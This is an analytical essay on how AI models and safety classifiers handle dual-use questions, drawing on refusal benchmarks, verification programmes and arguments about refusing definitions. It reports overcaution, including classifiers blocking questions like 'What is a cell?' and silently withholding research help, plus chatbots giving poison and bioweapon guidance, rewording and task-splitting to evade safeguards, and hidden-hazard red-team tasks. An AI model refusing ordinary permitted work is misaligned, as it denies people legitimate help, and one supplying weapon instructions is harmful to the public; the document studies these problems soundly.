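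OpenAI's approach assumes that a general answer is safer than a detailed one. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 20 models in *OpenSafeIntent*. They built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of a single task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them and later graded the answers. Four people also checked the final collection.

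Small changes in wording often changed whether a model answered safely. On average, models answered all five versions of a dual-use prompt safely in 53.24% of sets and all five unsafely in 21.39%. In the remaining 25.37%, the same model gave both safe and unsafe answers. Someone who is refused can therefore often get an unsafe answer by rewording the request, and an honest student may be refused because of how they worded a question.

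Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. The grader judged 58.14% of the general, non-operational answers unsafe, compared with 52.06% of the answers that did what the user asked. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task were the safest, with only 18.65% judged unsafe. For instance, a model might respond to a question about how thieves take over email accounts by explaining how to secure one.

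Uppaal and colleagues conclude that leaving out the procedure does not reliably make an answer safe, since a general answer can still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. That is plausible, but the percentages probably overstate the danger of general answers. Taken at face value, they imply that removing detail makes an answer more dangerous, which would be strange. Models may give general answers mostly to the riskier questions and direct answers to the milder ones. To separate the effect of generality from the effect of the question, researchers would have to compare general and detailed answers to the same question.

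Models were also less consistently safe when users asked for an explanation than when they asked for a plan. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that explanations can reveal how something works or fails. Alternatively, models may have learnt to respond more cautiously to requests that look like requests for instructions than to requests for understanding. In either case, developers can't assume that a question beginning with "why" or "how does" is harmless.

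Some failures came from models not following a rule they could apply. Uppaal and colleagues returned to the prompts that had produced unsafe answers and asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate. Several models, notably GPT-5.4, often chose a limited answer or a refusal, though they had earlier given unsafe detail. Other models more often chose an answer without limits. A clearer written policy might help the second group, but GPT-5.4 needs better training in following the limits it already identifies as appropriate.

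Reframing does not help with the bleach question, since useful advice on cleaning a bathroom safely would still have to name both products. That answer is acceptable because the fact is on public safety pages, which the "commonly known methods" part of OpenAI's policy can take into account.

### Weighing attack against defence

Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content and ignoring the user's stated purpose. They developed their five-dimension framework with security practitioners, who wrote and labelled prompts and then looked for pairs that seemed similar but deserved different treatment.

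| Dimension | What it measures | Example and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Scanning private code for common weaknesses: minimal |
| Offensive risk | How serious, widespread and lasting the harm could be | Tightening access permissions: negligible |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the response shows | Running an antivirus scan: needs no expertise |
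| Defensive benefit | How much the response could improve security | Looking for intrusions in a record of network traffic: significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Running an antivirus scan: extremely common |

The contribution rating rises as the model takes over more of an attack. The model contributes nothing if it checks code for syntax errors and a little if it looks for security weaknesses. If it also writes a program to exploit those weaknesses, it does the main technical work. If it then finds targets and runs the program against them, it has carried out nearly the whole attack.

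Technical complexity can increase both the risk and the benefit of a response. A response that shows real expertise could give a new ability to a novice attacker, but also to a small company without security staff. A simple response may add little to what an internet search would turn up. The framework therefore makes some allowance for freely available information, as California's SB 53 does, but bases it on how difficult the information is rather than on whether a particular source has published it.

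Each developer chooses its own policy for combining the ratings. The most restrictive example that Linder and colleagues give allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Applied literally, this policy could block harmless educational questions, such as where the word "phishing" comes from, because the answers do not improve anybody's security. Even a definition of SQL injection protects a website only after a programmer has learnt and used it. To protect teaching, a developer would need a more permissive policy or a broader idea of benefit.

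The ratings also depend on judgment. Experts disagreed about the expertise one task required, and Linder and colleagues say that estimates of how often honest users ask for something are highly subjective. They have not shown that an automatic classifier could assign the ratings reliably. Their examples show how a policy could distinguish between requests, but they did not test whether such a policy would prevent more harm or allow more legitimate work.

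An attacker can also split a job into small requests that would each get a low contribution rating. Linder and colleagues cite a real attack, GTG-1002, as an example, and accept that developers need other controls that cover many requests together. Other rules applied to one request at a time have the same problem. The problem is especially awkward for introductory explanations, because a developer who tried to stop an attacker from collecting harmless pieces would also stop a student from working through a syllabus.

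### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

Anthropic has drawn a line of this kind in a publicly available model. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked cybersecurity tasks or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic relaxed this rule in September 2026. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users may look for software vulnerabilities with the new version but may not develop exploits, which are working ways of taking advantage of them.

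The safeguards still route several dual-use tasks to Anthropic's Opus models, including writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), and searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. One likely reason for the last restriction is that people defending their own software usually have its source code, while an intruder often has only the compiled program.

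Anthropic expects users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Some of that drop comes from allowing work the company used to restrict, so the figure does not measure how much better the classifier has become at recognising harmless requests.

The line fits Linder and colleagues' ratings well, since they give searching for weaknesses a lower contribution rating than writing an exploit. It also reflects how useful the knowledge is to each side, since a defender can often fix a known weakness without attacking anything, while an attacker still has to turn the knowledge into a working attack.

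A rule that allows explaining a weakness but not writing an exploit for it gives more protection to a complicated program, where writing the exploit may take an expert weeks, than to a website open to SQL injection. The rule also hinders defenders, because a working exploit is good evidence that a weakness is serious, and a failed one can show that a repair has worked. Defenders' legitimate need for exploits is the main argument for treating some users differently.

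### Checking who is asking

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that developers sort sensitive content into categories and set the proof a user must provide to see each one. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to anyone, laboratory protocols for editing genes require proof of identity, and some information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. When a model's answer falls into a restricted category, the system checks the user's credentials before releasing the answer.

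Verification lets a developer treat users differently, so a vaccine researcher can receive the same detailed answer that the system withholds from an anonymous user. It also makes it harder to collect restricted information through many innocent-looking questions, since every question in the category requires the credential. An identity check leaves a record that may deter misuse and help investigators afterwards, though it does not reveal what someone intends.

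Wybitul argues that access controls can be a clear improvement where a model would otherwise refuse. Users who do not want to prove who they are get the same refusal as before, while those who do can get access. This holds only if the developer does not expand what the model refuses. Once a verification system exists, a developer may find it easier to restrict more content, on the grounds that serious users can apply for access.

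Wybitul accepts that restricting content that is now open has drawbacks, but considers them small in biology. He estimates that only 0.85% of requests would be affected even if every question about pathogens required verification. That figure is an average across all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. A microbiology student could need verification for most of a week's questions.

Anthropic now runs two programmes of this kind. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users can use Mythos. The Cyber Verification Program serves people who defend computer systems. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in biology and medicine a version that has safeguards designed for research and development and keeps the model's other restrictions. Anthropic developed this program with the US government and had enrolled the first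 participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1.

Early access can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company first gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations (about 200, according to SC Media) that protect critical software. They could then find and repair weaknesses before attackers had an equally capable model.

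### Students and small laboratories

Verified access gives the developer control over who can use a model. Anthropic and its government partners decide who counts as a legitimate scientist, and at first they made Mythos 5.1 available only to some American organisations. The company said it was working to include more domestic and international partners. Until it does, an equally qualified researcher in Kenya or Brazil has to use a weaker model for the same work.

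Wybitul recognises that some countries have no equivalent of the certificates a developer might ask for, and suggests working with regional authorities and reviewing applications by hand in the meantime. That could help a researcher at an established university, but it would probably do less for a small laboratory with no one to handle the paperwork, or for a self-taught programmer with no institution to vouch for them. Students have a particular problem because they need the knowledge to earn the credential.

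Cheaper access does not remove this barrier. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers around the world, but Fable 5.1 passes questions about life sciences research to an Opus model regardless of what the user pays.

Verification also links people's names to their questions. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and ways of reviewing usage that protect individuals. Even with those, someone might hesitate to ask about a poison or a disease if the question were recorded under their name. A developer can limit the problem by letting everyone ask introductory questions without verification, as Wybitul's example does with basic knowledge.

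That solution requires the developer to separate basic knowledge from restricted knowledge. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of concepts that harmless uses also require. If the developer restricts those concepts, beginners can't learn the subject from the model, but if it leaves them open, an unverified user can collect them all.

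## How often do models refuse basic explanations?

Most AI models now answer almost every basic question about biology. Claude Fable 5 was a prominent exception when Anthropic released it in June 2026, because its safety classifier blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older model. The Verge, a technology news site, found that Fable 5 would not explain what causes hay fever or how antibiotic resistance arises, though it answered some questions about DNA and cancer and gave an overview of the explosive TNT.

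These questions are too few to give a refusal rate, but they suggest that the classifier was not sorting questions by danger. An explanation of hay fever is useless to an attacker. The answer about TNT is also odd, because Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 would pass on most requests related to chemistry as well as biology.

The engineer Osmani listed other harmless requests that went to the older model, including "What is a cell?", a plea for help with nicotine withdrawal, and a question about the model's favourite lobe-finned fish. Osmani's examples are more reliable than the accompanying explanations. One explanation is that the letters "bio" triggered the switch, but its example word, "dependency", does not contain them.

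When a person asked about hay fever in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 can explain hay fever well, so the fallback matters little for a simple question. It matters more in a long piece of work that needs the stronger model. Some flagged prompts were also refused outright, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

### Anthropic's safety margin

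Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. For example, without special training, they had outperformed dedicated protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

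Both are reasons to restrict advanced research, but not to stop a model from defining a cell. Anthropic blocked such answers because it had chosen to release the model quickly with a crude classifier. It did not claim that the answers were dangerous, and it acknowledged that the safeguards were broader than they should be.

Anthropic later described part of this excess as a deliberate safety margin. Its diagram arranges requests from clearly benign, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. Any classifier makes mistakes near the boundary, so Anthropic moved the boundary into the benign side. The classifier then misses fewer dangerous requests, but it also blocks some that are very likely harmless. This is a good argument for blocking a question that resembles a dangerous one, but a weaker one for blocking a question about hay fever, which only a very wide margin would catch.

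According to Anthropic, the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though a biology student would have encountered them far more often.

### The August revision and Fable 5.2

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

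The 85% is a reduction from an unknown starting rate. In September Anthropic described it more narrowly, as a drop in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. An 85% drop would leave 13.5% of such requests blocked if the safeguards had blocked 90% at launch, or 6% if they had blocked 40%. Anthropic has also not explained how the classifier treats a question that is both elementary and about virology, such as "What is a virus?"

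Users kept joking about the blocking after the revision. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes an observer who complained that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The complaint is a quip rather than a test result, but the article also mentions users whose sessions had stopped in the middle of harmless work while Anthropic was adjusting the classifier.

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still has safeguards that limit what it does in biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers with verified access can use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to the safeguards. The difference was small, but the test does not consist of elementary questions. For protein design, Anthropic lists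 only the Mythos score. *Claude Mythos 5.2* does not report how often Fable 5.2 declines to give a basic explanation.

### Harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones

Researchers were measuring this kind of mistake well before Fable 5. The XSTest benchmark (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) contains 250 safe prompts in ten categories, one of which asks for definitions. According to the summary in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), models refused plainly safe requests when the wording resembled something unsafe. OR-Bench, a later benchmark, extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models it tested, the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests.

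Those results describe older models. Better evidence about recent ones comes from BioTIER, a benchmark of 542 biology prompts that 15 experts with doctorates wrote by hand. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides them into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse everyone |
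| Dual-use research knowledge | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to risky subjects | 144 | Answer everyone |

SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers, including some models from as early as 2022. Almost every model answered almost every harmless prompt. Many answered all of them, and none answered fewer than 75%. The models differed far more on the two sets of prompts they were supposed to refuse, with refusal rates ranging from under 10% to almost 100%.

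Fable 5 blocked almost all biology at launch, so it should have scored far below 75%, the lowest score, unless SecureBio left it out or counted the older model's replies as answers. Either way, the result suggests that most developers' models blocked much less than Fable 5 did.

The most cautious models refused somewhat more of the harmless prompts. SecureBio found that most of the refused prompts were close to a dangerous subject and few were about ordinary biology. A modest safety margin would produce this pattern. However, SecureBio gives a single score for all 144 harmless prompts, so it isn't clear how models do on definitions alone. The benchmark also does not yet grade the quality of answers, so a reply too vague to help a student would count as a success.

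Developers can apparently make a model answer fewer dangerous prompts without making it refuse more harmless ones. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began to refuse almost 30% more of the prompts it should refuse, while still answering harmless prompts as often as before. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer of the dangerous prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Any of these scores may therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

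### Harmless research tasks

Models refuse harmless requests for research help much more often than harmless requests for explanations. RefusalBench tests requests for research help with 141 prompts in 47 matched sets of three. Each set uses the same protein design task, such as planning how to make a molecule that attaches to a given protein, but changes the protein. In the benign version, it is an ordinary human protein. In the borderline version, it comes from a dangerous germ, and in the dual-use version, it is a toxin or belongs to an organism under the strictest controls.

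Since the task stays the same, a difference in refusals should come from the risk attached to the protein. The match is close but imperfect. In the one set of prompts that Weidener and colleagues print in part, the wording and the suggested software also vary slightly. They gave each prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026, and a panel of three AI models classified nearly all the answers. A reply counted as a refusal if the model declined or sidestepped the task.

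Refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Weidener and colleagues argue that ranking models by this rate is misleading, because a model can reach a high rate by refusing everything. They prefer a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model would score 1 if it refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refused both kinds equally often, for example by refusing all of them or none.

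| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
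| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Kimi refused the most and ranked near the bottom on J, while Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first on J. The overall refusal rate can also mislead when comparing models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Claude Opus 4.6 overall, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so nearly all the extra refusals were for harmless research.

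J also has a weakness, because it treats refusing a dual-use prompt as the right response even though those prompts have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a molecule that attaches to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also calculated J with 15 plainly harmful prompts in place of the dual-use ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those, which raised its J from 0.132 to 0.922, the second-highest score. Whether its low first score is a fault depends on whether a chatbot should help a stranger study a toxin, which can't be determined from refusal statistics.

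A model's developer predicted refusals better than its country of origin did. After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with the others, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in much the same way. Weidener and colleagues therefore think they measured Anthropic's whole service, including any filters around the model, and not just the model itself.

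Even so, Anthropic's refusals of benign prompts roughly followed a ranking that Weidener and colleagues had made before the test, which ordered the eight kinds of task by how directly somebody could act on the result. Its models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of an ordinary human protein, but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. This pattern resembles the distinction between explanation and instruction, but none of the prompts asked for a plain explanation, so RefusalBench's high rates are poor evidence that models won't define things.

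### Answers that help in part

A count of refusals also leaves out partial answers, which give some help and withhold some. Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially answered at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3% of the prompts and full answers to 16.2%. About a third of the partial answers from these nine models mentioned safety or possible misuse.

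Weidener and colleagues call this pattern "hedge-but-help" and want researchers to examine it more closely. A full procedure with a warning at the end would count as partial help, and so would a general account that leaves the procedure out, the kind of answer OpenAI trains its models to give with safe completions. Nobody has yet graded the contents of these answers, so the 64.3% could reflect a careful policy or one that lets harmful details through.

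### Suspicious words and hidden hazards

If a filter reacts mainly to alarming words, it will block harmless work and miss dangerous work described in neutral language. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested for both mistakes in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Fourteen experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 "red-team" requests that hide a hazard in an attached file. One of the routine tasks resembles work on antivenom, so it has to mention a toxin.

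The study tested 16 combinations of a model and agent software, running each one three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks, which were legitimate, and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, which contained hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the same words triggered both kinds of refusal.

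The comparison puts filters at a disadvantage because the experts designed the red-team tasks to get past a surface check and chose routine tasks full of words like "pathogen". A random sample of biologists' requests would probably give a less lopsided result. Wintermute and colleagues note only that journals had already published work like the routine tasks, so a system that refuses it is stricter than the journals. They don't regard the tasks as perfectly safe.

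Most of the refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had considered the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues see promise in having developers let the model examine the files before anything is blocked. When they asked models to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% when they only gave the models the task.

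That gain is small, and it came with more refusals of routine tasks. In one setup, GPT-5.5 refused 20% of these tasks when it had to judge them, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Being asked to look for danger may have made it more likely to treat any request as dangerous. Few requests got past the filters, so both figures rest on small samples.

### Dangerous answers from chatbots

Some users could not get an explanation of hay fever, but others reportedly got dangerous instructions. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some received step-by-step guidance that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report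 them to the authorities, which it was not legally required to do.

The *Journal* also reported a dispute inside OpenAI about how much its models should refuse. Executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would obstruct health researchers. OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk in biology at release and lowered the rating that autumn. The first rating was a precaution, since OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

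Scientists had described similar answers in April. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes experts who shared transcripts of chatbots giving detailed help with biological attacks. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, got such an answer while testing an AI company's unreleased product, so his case shows that a model could produce this help but not that the public could get it.

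These reports show that serious failures happened, but not how often. The Decoder's summary does not say how many of the hundreds received guidance, or whether anyone checked that it was correct. An employee's opinion that a student could follow a text is also weak evidence that the student would succeed, because many novices failed in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Some scientists made a similar point about the April report, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

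RefusalBench meas

s refusal rates on plainly harmful requests, but with only 15 prompts. GPT-5.5 refused on all 75 attempts, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused on only eight. Three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, each refused only once in 75 attempts. These three also answered nearly every benign prompt, so they would readily help both a researcher and someone planning an attack.

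## Is it incoherent to refuse to define something?

People who call it absurd to refuse to define a cell or a virus may mean any of four things. A refusal is self-defeating if it stops the rule behind it from working. It is inconsistent if the developer's reason for it applies just as well to things the developer allows. It is pointless if it prevents no harm. It is merely disproportionate if it prevents some harm but does too much damage to honest users.

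A library could make all four mistakes. Locking away the only copy of its rules would be self-defeating, because nobody could follow them. Banning one novel for containing a murder while lending out other murder stories would be inconsistent. Banning a novel that every bookshop sells would probably be pointless. Closing the whole fiction section to keep one novel from children might work, but everyone else would lose access to all the library's fiction.

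A rule is incoherent only if it is self-defeating or inconsistent. A critic can show this without evidence of how much harm the rule prevents. To show that a rule is pointless or that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, the critic has to know who is asking, what they could find elsewhere and how much damage they could do.

### Obeying a rule without knowing what it forbids

One argument is that nobody can follow a rule against something they aren't allowed to learn about:

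1. People can state, teach and obey a rule against X only if they can learn what X is.
2. Refusing to define X stops people from learning what X is.
3. Therefore, refusing to define X makes it impossible to state, teach or obey a rule against X.

If both premises were true, the refusal would be self-defeating. Legislators have come close to this mistake. An old Florida law made "the abominable and detestable crime against nature" punishable by up to twenty years in prison but did not define which acts it covered. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. State* (1971) that this wording was too vague. Federal judges later let some earlier convictions stand because Florida courts had already explained what the phrase covered. The definition did not have to be in the law itself, as long as people could find it somewhere.

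That is also the best reply to the argument. One chatbot's refusal to define phishing does not stop people from learning what phishing is, because they can still look it up in a dictionary or on their bank's website. The second premise is true only if nobody else provides the definition.

The argument also supports much less openness than it may seem to. People who have to follow a rule need to recognise what it forbids, but they don't usually need to know how to do it. For example, a person can obey the law against counterfeiting without knowing how to make a convincing banknote.

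The argument does succeed against a developer that keeps its own rules obscure. Suppose a company threatens to close the account of anyone who seeks "prohibited biological assistance", explains the phrase nowhere, and trains its model not to explain it either. Its customers would be in much the same position as people reading the Florida law. The company's staff also need a description of the forbidden subject. According to Linder and colleagues, developers usually begin with a detailed written policy and then derive training examples from it, so somebody has to describe what the model should refuse before it can learn to refuse it. (Whether the model needs the same knowledge is a separate question, on which the experiments are mixed.)

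A secret concept is harder to fit into a public rule. In the *Progressive* case, the American government could not publish a list of the secret ideas behind the hydrogen bomb without revealing them. It could still name the subject, and officials could tell the magazine which parts of its article were secret. Such a rule is difficult but not impossible to obey, since a writer may have to ask an official where the limit is.

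### If the definition contributes to harm, so does the rest of science

Another argument starts from the reason for refusing:

1. A developer who refuses an explanation because it contributes to a harmful skill must also refuse every other explanation that contributes to that skill.
2. A definition of SQL injection contributes to attacks on databases, but so do lessons on what a database is, how programs work and how to read.
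3. Therefore, a developer who refuses the definition for this reason must refuse most of computing, and reading too.

A developer can refuse some explanations and give others without being inconsistent, because explanations contribute to harm to different degrees. It can refuse only those that contribute a lot compared with the good they do. Learning to read adds almost nothing to anyone's ability to attack a database and is useful for nearly everything else. A working attack on a particular shop's website adds a great deal to that ability and has few other uses. Nobody can say exactly where the line between them falls, but these two cases are clearly on opposite sides of it.

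OpenAI's policy already has a threshold of this kind, because it depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The argument works only against a policy of refusing any answer that contributes at all to such an act.

A forum post from June 2026, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, makes a related objection to Anthropic's restrictions on helping people develop advanced language models. It calls the border between that work and other AI research "extremely blurry, if it exists at all". If there were no border, a rule based on one would treat similar requests differently for no reason. But the post also makes a more modest point, that the classifier would make mistakes even with a clean border, so researchers should expect it to block more than Anthropic says. This is a good complaint about the practical effect on researchers, since someone planning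 months of work needs to know what the model will help with.

The author also objects that Anthropic was withholding this help silently, whereas with biology and cybersecurity it told users that a different model was answering. A silent refusal is worse for honest users than an open one because they don't know to look elsewhere.

Pointing to clear cases answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes some refusals harder to defend. "What is a cell?" is as clearly harmless as any question, so a developer who refuses it needs a reason other than the difficulty of finding the line between harmless and harmful questions. That reason could be that many harmless answers can add up to something harmful, but this is true of nearly all teaching.

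A better reason for refusing is that an imperfect classifier may need a safety margin, like the one Anthropic used. A developer who reasons this way can admit that a definition is harmless and still refuse to provide it without contradiction. The remaining objection is that users lose useful answers when harmless questions are refused.

### Letting a weaker model answer

A fallback, such as Anthropic's for biology questions to Fable 5, invites a different charge of inconsistency:

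1. A developer who thought an answer was dangerous would not let any of its models give it.
2. The developer stops its strongest model from defining X, but lets a weaker model define it.
3. Therefore, the developer does not think that the definition of X is dangerous.

The conclusion is probably true, and Anthropic more or less accepts it. On its help page, Anthropic tells users whose message the system has blocked that they can resend it themselves to a less capable model, which a company trying to keep a definition secret would not do.

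The developer may still have a reason to switch models. Suppose a bank has a similar arrangement, in which its telephone system sends every caller who mentions a large transfer to a clerk whose computer can't make one. Some of these callers only want to know what a transfer is, and the clerk can tell them. The bank is willing to explain transfers, but it sends these callers to the clerk because the telephone system can't reliably distinguish them from fraudsters.

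The fallback works the same way. Both models can define a virus, but only the stronger one can give expert help with difficult research. Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the fallback because it is less capable in biology and so "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". If the classifier sends a harmless question to Opus 5 by mistake, the user still gets a definition, and if it correctly catches a dangerous question, the user gets less help. This makes a fallback easier to defend than a plain refusal, which would also withhold the definition.

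The argument does work against a developer that calls the definition itself dangerous but lets another of its models provide it. It would also work if the fallback model could give nearly as much dangerous help as the main one, since switching would then protect nobody. Each time a company replaces its fallback model, as Anthropic has done, it needs to check that the new one is also weak enough in the restricted subject.

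A better case for inconsistency comes from *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave. The document lists signs that a model is too cautious, such as refusing a reasonable request because of "possible but highly unlikely harms". Yet Anthropic's biology classifier deliberately blocks some requests that the company considers very likely harmless.

These two policies are compatible. *Claude's Constitution* is about the model's judgement, while the classifier follows separate rules and has to decide quickly. A company could reasonably trust the model's judgement on most subjects but want an extra check on those where one mistake could be catastrophic. However, a student who can't get an explanation has little reason to care which part of the service blocked it, and the result for that student is what Anthropic wanted its model to avoid.

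### When the answer is already in an encyclopedia

Perhaps the most natural complaint about refusing a definition is that anyone can look it up:

1. Refusing to answer a question prevents harm only if the person asking can't easily get the answer elsewhere.
2. Anyone can find the definition of X in an encyclopedia.
3. Therefore, refusing to define X prevents no harm.

This is a charge of pointlessness. A developer who refuses the definition may be wasting everyone's time, but there is no contradiction in that.

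One reply is that a published fact can stay obscure for decades if nobody has a reason to look for it. In 1851 an American locksmith, Alfred Charles Hobbs, astonished London by picking two locks that were thought to be secure. According to a passage in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, from 1856, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier but, fortunately for the owners of safes, "very few people did know".

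That reply is good for information that someone would have to know where to find, such as a technique in the middle of a long article. It is much weaker for a definition, because a person who asks a chatbot "What is phishing?" already knows the word and can type the same question into a search engine. The method of picking a famous lock also contained far more information than a definition of lock-picking, which any Victorian householder could have given.

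A different reply is that developers shouldn't excuse themselves by pointing to what other developers do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses scientists who think publishing a risky result does no harm because another team will soon publish it anyway. If every team reasons this way, they all publish. Shevlane and Dafoe advise scientists to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. They give the same advice to scientists who argue that their paper adds little to the existing literature.

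When a developer says that a rival's chatbot would give dangerous instructions anyway, this is a good answer, because the developers could all refuse. It does not help much with an encyclopedia definition. Even if every AI company refused to define phishing, encyclopedias would still define it, and so would banks that want their customers to recognise it.

A refusal can also have a purpose other than preventing harm. A shopkeeper might refuse to sell a knife to a man who says he wants to stab somebody, even if the shop next door would sell him one. Similarly, in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic wants the model to hesitate to give detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because giving them freely would not be in keeping with the model's character. This reason is coherent, but it applies only when the request points towards harm.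 Asking what a word means does not, and the same document treats the public availability of information as a reason to worry less about providing it.

The encyclopedia argument therefore works against a policy of refusing to give common definitions in order to keep people from learning them, but not against a safety margin, because the developer isn't trying to keep the definition from anyone. Still, refusing to give a common definition prevents nothing, so all of the margin's benefit has to come from its effect on other questions.

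### The lock-picking controversy

Hobbs's success also started a public dispute about whether to explain lock-picking at all. One of the two locks, made by Bramah, had stood for decades in a shop window in Piccadilly, beside a notice offering 200 guineas to anyone who could devise an instrument to pick it (David Churchill, *The spectacle of security*, 2015). *The Times* feared that interest in lock-picking would spread to circles "where perfection in the operation is not at all to be desired". Some journalists chose not to explain how Hobbs had done it, in case they taught burglars.

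The Spectator's *Society of Arts*, a report from January 1852, describes a lecture in which Hobbs explained how to pick several kinds of lock. When he reached the Bramah lock, the chairman asked the audience whether, as a matter of policy, Hobbs should explain that one too. An overwhelming majority said yes, though people who had chosen to attend a lecture about locks were hardly neutral.

The best-known defence of openness appeared the next year in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, which George Dodd compiled, Charles Tomlinson edited and Hobbs corrected. Hobbs and Dodd wrote that rogues "are very keen in their profession" and already knew more about it than honest people could teach them. They compared the dispute with an earlier one over London milk. Timid people had objected to reports of how sellers adulterated it, fearing that the reports would teach others to do the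 same. They replied that milkmen already knew all about it, and that the reports had only taught customers to be careful.

Their argument is roughly this:

1. Dishonest people already know about a weakness, or will be the first to make use of it.
2. Honest people can protect themselves against the weakness only if they know about it too.
3. Therefore, keeping quiet about the weakness does more harm to honest people than to dishonest ones.

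If this is right, refusing to describe a danger defeats its own purpose, because it makes people less safe. But whether it does so depends on what burglars know and what householders can do about it. The question is therefore whether refusing does more harm than good, and the rule itself is not contradictory.

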